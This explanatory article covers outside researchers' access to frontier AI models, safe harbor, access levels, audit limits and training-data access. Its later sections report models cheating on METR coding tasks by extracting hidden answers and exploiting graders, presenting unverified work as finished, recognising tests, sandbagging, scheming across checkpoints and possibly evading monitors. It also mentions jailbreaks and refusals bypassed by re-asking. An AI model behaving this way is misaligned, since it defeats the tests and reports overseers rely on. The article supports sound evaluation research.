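# External researcher access and safe harbor for AI safety research

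## What external access and safe harbor mean

External researcher access means letting people who do not work for an AI company study that company's models. A safe harbor is a promise or law that protects these people from lawsuits or account bans when they test a model in good faith. A few companies own the most capable models and run them on their own computers, so outsiders who want to know whether one of these models is dangerous, or whether its maker has described it accurately, need both access and this protection.

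### Models, weights and services

A large language model is a neural network, a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train the model by having it predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text and adjusting the weights slightly after each batch to improve the predictions. Further training, known as fine-tuning, then changes the model's behavior so that it follows instructions and refuses some of them. The result is a file, and anyone who has it and enough hardware can run the model, watch its inner workings as it runs, or train it further however they like, including to remove its refusals.

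Most people never have access to the file. They type into a website or write a program that sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the company's servers do the calculation and send back text. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) points out that a deployed system typically combines a core model with smaller models and other software. Some of the smaller models are classifiers that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. The company can also monitor traffic and close accounts.

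The safety of a model is different from the safety of the service built on it, and an outsider can have trouble telling which one a test has measured. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that does not respond to a harmful request. A filter may have caught the request, the model may have declined, or the website may have cut the answer off.

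*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the usual definitions of open and closed models. A closed model has private weights, and outsiders can reach it only through interfaces the developer controls. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyzes the properties of a model, a system or the organization running it. Red teaming is evaluation by attack. In computer security, a red team is a group authorized to imitate an adversary. AI researchers use the term more broadly, and Longpre and colleagues apply it to outsiders who probe released systems for all sorts of flaws, with or without the company's explicit consent. Much of this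 work is jailbreaking, which means finding inputs that get a model to do things it was trained to refuse.

### Who the outsiders are

An external researcher is anyone who studies a model but isn't employed by its developer. This includes academics, nonprofit evaluators, journalists, and hobbyists with a subscription.

An auditor has a narrower job than an external researcher. Brundage and colleagues describe an audit as a systematic examination of an organization's records, technology and claims by a qualified party, ending in assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organization meets a standard. The audits they describe would rely on deep access to non-public information. A researcher does not have to provide that assurance. She chooses her own question and can publish one alarming result without assessing the rest of the company. Regulators, unlike auditors and researchers, can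 legally compel answers, within the limits set by statute.

Ordinary users are harder to distinguish from researchers because both often have the same kind of account. But a researcher deliberately asks for things the company forbids, and to the company her logs may look a lot like a criminal's.

A company's usage policy lists what people may not do with its models, and its terms of service let it enforce that list by closing accounts or going to court. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a brief on the policies of seven large developers, found none that gave outside researchers comprehensive protection. The policies did not allow jailbreaking ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to look for threats to US national security. Longpre and colleagues add that AI companies can block individual researchers because using their models requires an account, whereas researchers can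 study search engines anonymously.

### Permission, safe harbor and access right

External researchers can rely on the company's permission, a safe harbor, or a legal right of access. People often confuse these, but they do quite different things.

Imagine a linguist named Ines. She has noticed that a popular chatbot refuses, in English, to explain how to make a poison, and she wants to know whether it also refuses in Zulu. (The question is realistic. Longpre and colleagues list weaknesses in languages with little training text among the flaws that outsiders have found.)

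Suppose first that the company admits Ines to a research program and lends her a version of the model with the outer filters switched off. She has permission and can see things that no customer sees, but the company wrote the terms. If it closes the program, she has no right to stay. If she tries something the agreement doesn't mention, she may be breaking the terms of service like anyone else.

Suppose instead that the company has no program but has publicly promised not to sue or suspend people for good-faith safety testing. Ines can buy an ordinary subscription and send her Zulu prompts without fearing for her account. But the promise doesn't entitle her to the version without filters or an early look at the next model. If the company takes the chatbot off the market, the promise still stands but no longer helps her.

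Or suppose a statute lets approved researchers demand records of how the chatbot performs in smaller languages. The company never invited Ines and doesn't want her studying the chatbot, but it has to hand over the records because a regulator or a court can make it. However, the statute may not mention jailbreaking, and if Ines tries her prompts on her own account, the company can still close it.

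Each of these has a counterpart as of late 2026. On March 25, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty, which invites the public to report safety and abuse problems in its products, even those that would not count as security flaws. The program gives permission for the kinds of testing it covers.

The clearest safe harbor text comes from HackerOne, a company that hosts bug-reporting programs for other organizations. Its *Safe Harbor* offers clients a standard statement for AI research, including attempts to bypass a model's safety measures. A client that adopts the statement declares good-faith research to be authorized and promises not to take legal action over it. Adopting the statement does not change which systems the client's program covers, so researchers gain legal protection but no additional access.

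Safe harbor overlaps somewhat with permission, since declaring research authorized is a way of permitting it. Under HackerOne's standard, it differs because the company may not withdraw the protection retroactively and should not be the sole judge of whether the research was in good faith. The company can still stop future work, but it cannot punish researchers for work they did while the protection applied. The promise binds only the organization that makes it, so a prosecutor or another company could still object.

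An access right for AI services is the newest of the three and the least developed. The European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, entitles researchers vetted by an authority to certain data from the largest platforms and search engines. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the act, its first such designation of an AI chatbot (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (Pinsent Masons, *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*), so as of December 2026 nobody yet knows how much access researchers will get in practice. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the Commission's supervision over the coming months to settle many of the open questions (2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI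 and the EU*).

Researchers still usually get the deepest kinds of access with the developer's permission. Brundage and colleagues note that developers typically share non-public information with outside assessors under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessors' work.

### Structured access

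Most of these arrangements are based on an idea called structured access. When Shevlane (2022) wrote *Structured Access*, AI researchers were debating "publication norms", or which models and code to publish and which to hold back. He thought the debate centered on the wrong question. A trained model is a file that people can copy and inspect, but it is also a tool, and a developer can let people use the tool in limited ways without giving them the file.

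Shevlane uses a chatbot called DialoGPT to argue against relying on selective publication. Its developers at Microsoft worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with the model unless they found substitute code online, and then they could use it without restriction. However much Microsoft removed from the file, it could not have blocked the bad uses while allowing the good ones. A developer also cannot take back a published file or stop people who have it from sharing it.

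Structured access replaces the file with a controlled interaction, and the controls come in two layers:

- *Use controls* govern who may use the model and for what. A developer can build them into the software or into the procedure around it. To keep a model out of medical diagnosis, for instance, it could strip medical text from the training data, or it could vet users and turn away those who want a diagnosis tool.
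- *Modification and reproduction controls* stop users from altering the model or building their own version of it. Without them the first layer is worth little, because a user with the weights can retrain the safety features away.

Both layers are much easier to maintain when the model stays on the developer's servers, which is why the API became the standard form. In 2019, OpenAI gave GPT-2 what it called a staged release, publishing larger and larger versions and finally the full weights when it saw no significant misuse, as it later told the US government. In 2020, it released GPT-3 through an API instead. The first reason it gave was that selling access would help pay for research. Another was control. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* quotes the company as saying that an API "feels inherently safer" than an open release, whose terms nobody can adjust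 once harmful uses turn up. The practice probably stuck in large part because it served both commercial interest and caution. By September 2026, the top four models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used ranking, were all closed, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

Proposals mostly keep the same design but vary how strict it is. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would allow broad and even anonymous use of deliberately limited models, require registration for stronger ones, and reserve frontier models (the most capable of their time) for vetted organizations and purposes.

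Shevlane had researchers in mind as well as customers. He suggested that an outsider could write a tool for analyzing a model's internals and upload it to the developer, who would run it and send back the results. He also suggested a deeper interface for trusted researchers who agree not to share anything that would help someone copy the model. Customers got their form of structured access quickly, but researchers have had to wait longer for theirs. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often still have only black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot look inside the model.

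Shevlane considers the objection that structured access concentrates power in the companies. He replies that publishing a model lets each user do as they like with it but gives them no say in how everyone else uses it. To give people that say, a society would have to regulate access. Governments could, for example, require developers to give outside researchers some minimum level of access.

This is a fairly convincing answer about users, but it works less well for scrutiny. A researcher who wants to check the company's judgment is asking only to examine the model, not for a say in how others use it, and under structured access the company being checked decides who can examine it. Shevlane's remedy depends on someone other than the company setting the terms.

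### Open-weight models as a partial substitute

Researchers who struggle to get access to closed models can study open ones, and many do. Anyone with the weights can examine the model without permission. AISI says that certain kinds of safety research, including some of its own, require weights. It also points out that a provider cannot change or retire a model that people have already downloaded, which matters to anyone trying to repeat an experiment.

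The best open models are also close behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each leading open model's score on a common index on December 3, 2026, and found when a public closed model had first reached it. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. In May, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had estimated the average lag at four months. Brundage and colleagues count a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best, so Kimi qualifies.

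These figures may make the open models look somewhat better than they are. Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted some time after January 2025, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests whose questions are secret.

Open models also seem to gain hacking ability, one of the capabilities safety researchers worry about most, later than general ability. In October 2026, Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the leading open model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind closed models. AISI's July tests of two earlier models found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2, one of those two, was probably the most capable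 open-weight model at its release, but found it significantly weaker at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

A delay of a few months probably doesn't matter much for general questions about how language models work. But someone who can study only open weights will encounter a new dangerous ability months after a closed model has made it available to people.

The other shortcoming would remain even if the gap closed completely, because no company oversees an open-weight model running on a researcher's own machine. Monitoring, classifiers and bans all depend on controlling access, and AISI observes that nobody can apply them universally once the weights are public. The main safeguard left is the model's own training to refuse, which can be easy to get around. When DeepSeek V4-Pro declined some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers overcame the refusals by asking again a few times.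 Researchers can learn a good deal about DeepSeek V4-Pro from results like this, but not whether ChatGPT's filters work or whether OpenAI notices when someone gets past them. Nor could Ines learn from testing open models how the chatbot she started with behaves in Zulu.

Open weights also don't show how a developer made the model. The Open Source Initiative, the body that defines open-source software, asks for an account of a model's training data. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account it asks for.

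## Levels of access to a finished model and what each can show

How much a researcher can learn about a finished model depends heavily on her level of access. With black-box access, she can only choose inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds things like token probabilities, fine-tuning or the model's written reasoning. White-box access lets her inspect the model's weights and run computations on its inner workings. Researchers define these levels differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) counts fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count the written reasoning as black-box. Test results are easier to interpret when the testers list exactly what they could do.

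### From sampling to full weights

The lowest level is sampling, which means sending a prompt and reading the reply, usually many times and by program. Ines, the linguist with the question about poison, can use it to show that the chatbot gives dangerous answers in Zulu, since one such answer is enough, but she can't use it to prove that the chatbot will never give one.

Ines can learn more from each prompt if she also sees token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, then usually picks one partly at random. The text shows only the token it picked. With the probabilities, Ines might find that the chatbot's refusal began with a token that had a 97% chance, while a token that would have started a real answer had 2%. By sampling alone, she might have needed dozens of tries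 to notice that. She still learns nothing about how the chatbot would respond to prompts she hasn't sent.

Many models now write out a chain of thought before they answer, and companies often hide the raw version from ordinary users. With access to it, Ines could see whether the model misunderstood her Zulu or understood it and refused, though she couldn't be sure the written reasoning was complete. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), which reports the company's safety testing of a new family of models, describes cases in which the model's tools had failed. The model's reasoning sometimes included a plan to disclose the failure, but its final answer then presented unverified work as finished.

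Fine-tuning access lets an outsider train the model further on their own examples. Safety training often suppresses a dangerous ability without removing it, and Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. Fine-tuning therefore helps researchers estimate the worst that a determined person could get out of the model, but it can't show how often the unaltered model misbehaves.

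A helpful-only model, which lacks the training or filters that produce refusals, shows more directly what a model can do. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in OpenAI's new family, before its release. It tested two ordinary checkpoints and a "railfree" version, apparently OpenAI's term for a helpful-only model, with the biological content filters switched off. OpenAI reports that these versions set records on several expert-level biology tests. The best score on one, World-Class Bio, was 68.3%, about nine points above GPT-5.5. In the public product, refusals might have hidden some of that knowledge. But a test with the safeguards off can't show whether they work.

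The next level gives access to activations and gradients. Activations are the numbers a model computes on the way from input to output. Gradients measure how much a chosen result would change if some number in the calculation changed slightly, so an attacker can use them to find prompt edits that make a harmful answer more likely. Activations also help show what information the model has picked up. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who suspects that a model panders to its users' politics. Sampling only lets her collect examples in which it doesn't. If she trains a small classifier, called a probe, on the activations and it can't distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, she has stronger evidence that the model isn't adjusting its answers. Activations can't yet provide a full account of how a large model will behave in new situations.

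The highest level of access is a copy of the weights. All the audit techniques Casper and colleagues list that need a model's internals also work through an interface that runs the researcher's computations on the company's servers, though the researcher can't copy the model that way. A copy mainly adds the independence that open-weight models already give researchers. As with those models, Ines couldn't learn from the weights alone whether the company's account monitoring would detect her prompts.

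### How much sampling can rule out

The limits of sampling are easy to calculate. Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of prompts, and Ines tries *n* prompts drawn independently and at random. The chance that she sees no failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

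After 100 clean trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. Ines needs about 300,000 clean trials to rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000. If one trial fails, the upper bound after *n* trials rises to about 4.7/*n*, so she needs about 470,000 trials in total.

Rare failures matter for a popular service. A chatbot that fails once in 100,000 conversations and has 100 million conversations a day fails a thousand times a day. OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy. At that rate, an outsider would need about 35,000 random turns for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. OpenAI made its forecast by taking past ChatGPT conversations and having the new model rewrite the last reply. Outsiders can't use this method without records of real use.

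The 3/*n* rule also depends on several assumptions:

- The prompts are a random draw from the ones that matter. A failure rate belongs to a model together with a mix of prompts, and an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random. If a model misbehaves only when it meets a secret phrase, it will almost certainly pass 300,000 ordinary trials.
- The trials are independent. A thousand prompts reworded 300 times each are worth far less than 300,000 separate ones.
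- The tester spots every failure. If her grading catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.
- The model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use.

Deeper access helps most with the first assumption. A researcher who can read token probabilities can see a 1-in-100,000 chance of a particular token with a single query, instead of sampling until it appears. With gradients, she can search for inputs that cause failures. She can also alter activations directly, which Casper and colleagues say makes some kinds of failure easier to find. But a search that finds nothing doesn't produce a percentage. How reassuring it is depends on how good the search was, which researchers can test by planting a flaw and checking whether the search finds it.

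### When a model can tell it is being tested

The last assumption is the hardest to defend because evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, may change the model's behavior. If a model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, 300,000 trials without a failure bound only its failure rate in tests, and running more of them wouldn't show how often it fails elsewhere.

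OpenAI looked for a broader behavior it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored. A second model read GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought and flagged such passages. These passages were very rare when OpenAI replayed real conversations but much more common in some artificial tests, especially impossible coding tasks. This suggests that realistic tests reduce the problem, although the second model could only flag reasoning that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote down.

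Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and scheming, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. OpenAI points out that the newer model may recognize tests less often, or may recognize them without mentioning it. Apollo also checked for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly to hide an ability. When it gave the model a reason to answer incorrectly, accuracy didn't fall. In another sandbagging test, the model was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples.

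OpenAI told its models to follow rules about the wording of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In chains of thought about 5,000 tokens long, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the rules 1.3% of the time, up from 0.4% for GPT-5.5. The rate is still low, but a model that gets better at controlling its reasoning may also get better at hiding things in it.

Raw reasoning can therefore show that a model recognized a test but can't rule it out. A probe on the activations could help in principle, as in the example about users' politics. But this would be difficult in practice, because tests differ from real conversations in many ways and a probe might pick up a difference that doesn't affect the model's behavior. Outsiders had also had little chance to try as of January 2026, when Charnock and colleagues wrote that no external evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model.

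### The case against relying on black-box audits

The argument of Casper and colleagues can be put in four premises:

1. An audit should find rare and worst-case failures, and should help people understand and fix them.
2. Sampling can't do this reliably.
3. White-box access and information about a model's development let auditors do much more.
4. Companies can provide both without much risk of leaks.

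"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" concludes that audits meant to be rigorous need more than black-box access. It also calls for auditors to state what access they had, since a weak audit can create unwarranted trust in a system.

Cathy O'Neil, an algorithm auditor, rejects the first two premises in mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). She argues that an auditor's job is to decide whether something is going wrong, for instance whether a health-care algorithm treats Black patients badly. In her view, finding the cause is a job for engineers, and an auditor who was also paid to fix problems would have a conflict of interest. She doesn't care how a system reasons as long as it consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests.

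This reply is strong on explanation and repair, which take up a good part of the original argument, but weaker on rare failures. Casper and colleagues say there are so many possible inputs that auditors have to guess which ones to try. O'Neil answers that she doesn't guess, because she uses all the historical data she can get on how the system treated real people. A hiring tool may have years of such data, but an unreleased model has none, and data on past use can't include a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

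*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Such access works on any kind of system, and the paper considers its results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. Evaluation awareness undermines that guarantee. The paper leaves open when auditors need stronger access, so it disagrees with Casper and colleagues less than it first appears to.

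The third premise has mixed support. Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box attacks are competitive and that prompts written by people are among the most effective. Researchers found several of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on open models and then trying them on the closed ones. A skeptic could conclude that outsiders don't need the closed model's internals. Casper and colleagues answer that different methods find different failures. Gradient searches, for instance, often produce gibberish that no human tester would think to try. This is a good argument for adding white-box attacks to an audit. The argument from interpretability, the study of how models work inside, depends more on tools that were still immature when the paper was written.

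For the fourth premise, they propose structured access, on-site work for auditors, and confidentiality contracts, though they admit that some interface outputs could help someone reconstruct a model.

Whether black-box access is enough seems to depend on the claim being tested. It can prove that a chatbot explains poisons in Zulu, but it isn't enough to support a company's claim that a model has no hidden dangerous behavior.

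### What researchers said they needed

For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) classified 66 papers and interviewed 12 researchers to find out what access safety researchers use. Of the 37 papers from company labs, 26 studied only models the lab had built. One of the 18 academic papers did the same, while ten used open models, five used an API, and two used a mix.

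The level of access also varied with the kind of research. Five of the 15 evaluation papers relied only on an API, but none of the 19 alignment papers or 25 interpretability papers did. Alignment papers usually fine-tuned a model, and interpretability papers often inspected or changed its activations. These counts show what researchers did with the access they had, which may be quite different from what they wanted to do. The sample also leans toward industry because it started with papers by five AI companies and labs, then added work that cited them.

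The interviews partly fill this gap. Seven researchers, all based mainly in universities, said they often chose projects based on the access they had. Eight complained that they lacked information about the models. In one published case, an author attributed a model's behavior to a type of training that he later learned the model had never had. Researchers who ran evaluations were more content with sampling, although one doctoral student said that statistically significant results could get expensive. Many university groups could not afford a test with 300,000 trials.

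Bucknall and Trager recommend a special research API with these features:

- more information about each model
- token scores and a choice of sampling methods
- fine-tuning
- old versions that stay available
- families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size

Most of this is grey-box access. Interpretability researchers wanted nearly full access, but in 2023 even they doubted that their methods were ready for the largest models. One was fairly sure that no existing approach could support confident claims about safety.

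### Access Levels for dangerous-capability tests

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks companies that sign it to give external evaluators "appropriate" access. It allows three standards for this, namely best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative processes, but doesn't spell out what any of them requires. Charnock and colleagues tried to fill the gap for tests of dangerous capabilities. They separate access to the model from information about it and from the time allowed, and combine the three into Access Levels:

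| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Sampling before release, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, raw reasoning, safety classifiers on or off | AL1 plus fine-tuning, token probabilities, choice of sampling method, classifier responses | AL2 plus activations, gradients, custom training objectives, direct access to classifiers |
| Information | Standing instructions to the model, topics in the training data, list of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | AL1 plus detailed test methods and settings used in deployment | AL2 plus a breakdown of training data, full internal test reports and transcripts |
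| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| Suggested for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

The match with the Code is the researchers' own interpretation. For example, the Code says that evaluators who study a model after its release should get the version with the fewest safeguards, along with its chain of thought. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should get the same access before release, because the security risks and costs are similar. Their inference is sensible, but a company could read the Code differently. The researchers also warn that following best practice may not be enough to comply.

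Evaluators usually got less access than AL1. As of January 2026, their black-box access sometimes included the chain of thought, but they had limited information about the model, which they often couldn't verify. They had days to work, although the Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In that time, Charnock and colleagues say, testers can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones.

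Extra access of one kind can only partly make up for a shortage of another. With token probabilities, evaluators need fewer samples, so they can learn more from a short test. But a week is too short to make use of a large set of internal documents, and a hidden trigger phrase is still very hard to find by sampling, even with the whole training dataset. Charnock and colleagues think companies could already offer AL2. Companies had previously provided several parts of it, including fine-tuning and token probabilities, and OpenAI and Anthropic had given the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety classifiers to test.

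### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol with more access than many evaluators get. It had API access to the final checkpoint, a railfree version, and the model with its raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its coding software, answers to a risk questionnaire, reports of internal incidents, and other benchmark scores. METR did not list fine-tuning, token probabilities, or activations among the access it received. OpenAI had to approve the published text.

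METR wanted to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with a 50% success rate. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the model attempts over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, and METR calculates the time horizon from the results.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would grade its work. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

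| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. If cheating counts as failure, the model gets no credit for tasks it might have solved honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for finding a loophole, and the resulting estimate of 270 hours is far beyond the range in which the task set is reliable. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work.

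METR doesn't say which of its findings came from the raw reasoning. It reports substantial awareness of the situation and "reasoning about the evaluation environment", which it could hardly have seen elsewhere. Apollo's low figure doesn't necessarily contradict this, because Apollo counted only explicit mentions of an alignment test and the two organizations used different tasks.

The raw reasoning could help METR detect cheating, but neither it nor white-box access could have settled what a time horizon should count. More time to close the loopholes, or permission to fine-tune the model not to use them, might have helped. Without a usable measurement, METR relied on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged from these that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond existing models at software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research.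 That judgment may well be right, but it depends partly on OpenAI's own numbers.

METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, since a company that catches this much would probably catch worse. METR would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because training might have taught it to evade monitoring. METR thinks a traditional pre-release test could not check for this, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

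## Access to training data, checkpoints and the training process

Outside researchers can learn little from a finished model about how its developer made it, and nothing about what it has done inside the company. To study these things, they need process access, which covers training data, checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), logs, and conversations with staff.

### What the finished model can't show

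If Ines finds that the chatbot gives dangerous answers in Zulu, she still doesn't know why. The developer may have trained it on very little Zulu text or left Zulu out of the safety training, and these problems need different fixes. Even with a copy of the weights, she might not be able to tell which it was, because nobody can reliably infer the training data from them.

Test scores are hard to interpret for a similar reason. If the questions from a public test were in the training data, the model may be reproducing memorized answers. Someone with the data can search for the questions, but everyone else has to infer whether they were included. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister et al., 2023) describes a way to do this with token probabilities. A model that wasn't trained on a test should assign similar probabilities to its questions in any order.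 If it assigns a much higher probability to the published order than to shuffled versions, it was probably trained on the file. The method misses questions that reached the training data in some other order.

Researchers also can't tell from a finished model when a behavior appeared. With Anthropic's permission, Apollo Research compared an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 with the released version in *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*. The released version schemed half as often as the early one when the testers neither gave it a goal nor nudged it toward one, but there was no significant change when they nudged it strongly. Testing the released model alone could not have revealed the drop. Comparing two checkpoints doesn't explain it, though, since later training might have weakened the tendency or only made it harder to trigger.

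To explain a modern model's behavior, researchers need to know what its training rewarded. Much of that behavior comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If the model can fool the grader, training rewards it for doing so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) summarizes joint work by Apollo and OpenAI showing that models can increasingly favor a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning goes on.

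Finally, companies use models internally before they release them, sometimes with weaker safeguards. An outsider who studies the released product sees none of that.

### What open training records have made possible

The best-known discovery from open training data is that LAION-5B contained links to images of child sexual abuse. LAION, a German nonprofit, published the dataset in 2022 as a list of about 5.85 billion links to web images, with captions. Developers trained image generators, including Stable Diffusion, on parts of it. Because the list was public, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory could search it for abuse images. He published the results in December 2023 as *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*.

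LAION had scored how likely each image was to be unsafe, and Thiel used these scores to narrow the search. He then relied mainly on PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that compares images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material, so he didn't have to look at the images himself. He also searched for images similar to the matches, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped verify the results. Thiel found 3,226 suspected entries, about one per 1.8 million links, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number was probably higher, because many links no longer worked and PhotoDNA recognizes only images already on file.

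Nobody could have counted these entries by sampling from an image generator, because an abusive output wouldn't show whether the generator had trained on abuse images or had combined other things it had learned. LAION withdrew the dataset and in August 2024 released a new version without 2,236 of the links. Openness also had a drawback here, since everyone who downloaded the original list had received those links.

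Open-weight language models rarely come with a full account of their training data. Pythia, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, is one of a few exceptions (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023). It consists of 16 models with between 70 million and 12 billion weights, released with the training data, the code and 154 checkpoints per model. Models that used the same version of the data were trained on it in the same order, so researchers can work out which data each one had processed by any checkpoint.

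The Pythia team used this to test whether a model is more likely to memorize text it sees late in training, and found that the order made little difference. In another experiment, they went back to earlier checkpoints and repeated the last part of training with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. The resulting models showed less gender bias on standard tests. Because the team changed only the data, this is much stronger evidence about the cause of a behavior than Ines could get from a finished model.

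OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a similar project with larger models. It has released weights, training data, code, logs and hundreds of checkpoints, and its third generation, from November 2025, also includes the data and checkpoints from the later stages of training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of a small OLMo model to follow instructions. Contrary to what most people would expect, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens then did over 2% worse on several standard tests than one trained on 2.3 trillion.

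These projects are good for learning how training works in general. But their models are far less capable than the best closed ones, and the projects can't show what OpenAI or Anthropic rewarded in a particular training run.

### Apollo's case against testing only the final checkpoint

Outside testers of closed models have usually received the final checkpoint, or something close to it, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 29, 2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough. Some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. And evaluation awareness can make test results misleading.

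Apollo Research worries most about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Its *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) argues that a scheming model escapes detection only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and people can't understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do elsewhere. A half-trained model may not yet meet both conditions. If a model schemes clumsily midway through training and skillfully by the end, only a tester with access to the earlier checkpoints will detect the scheming.

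This argument depends on scheming being easier to detect during training, which Apollo considers likely but very uncertain. Scheming could instead stay hidden throughout. Apollo also says that nobody has yet seen a schemer emerge in the wild, so nobody knows for certain how to test for one, even with perfect access. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it plans to carry out these assessments itself. Still, examining earlier checkpoints seems worthwhile even if the chance of detecting scheming is modest.

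On October 1, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence if it wants to continue safely. They concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that align and control it or its successors. Each claim calls for different records:

| Claim | Records needed to check it | What to look for |
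|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Fine-tuning data; reinforcement-learning tasks and graders; the model's attempts and their scores | High scores for deceptive or forbidden behavior |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | Checkpoints with raw reasoning; full results of the company's own tests | A tendency that appeared during training and later vanished from view |
| No model attempted subversion in internal use | Logs of what models did; a list of which systems the company monitors; alerts and staff responses | Unmonitored systems, and alerts that staff dismissed |
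| Monitors would detect subversive reasoning | Raw reasoning; a record of changes made during training; the monitors themselves | Planted cases that monitors miss, and training that made reasoning look better than it was |

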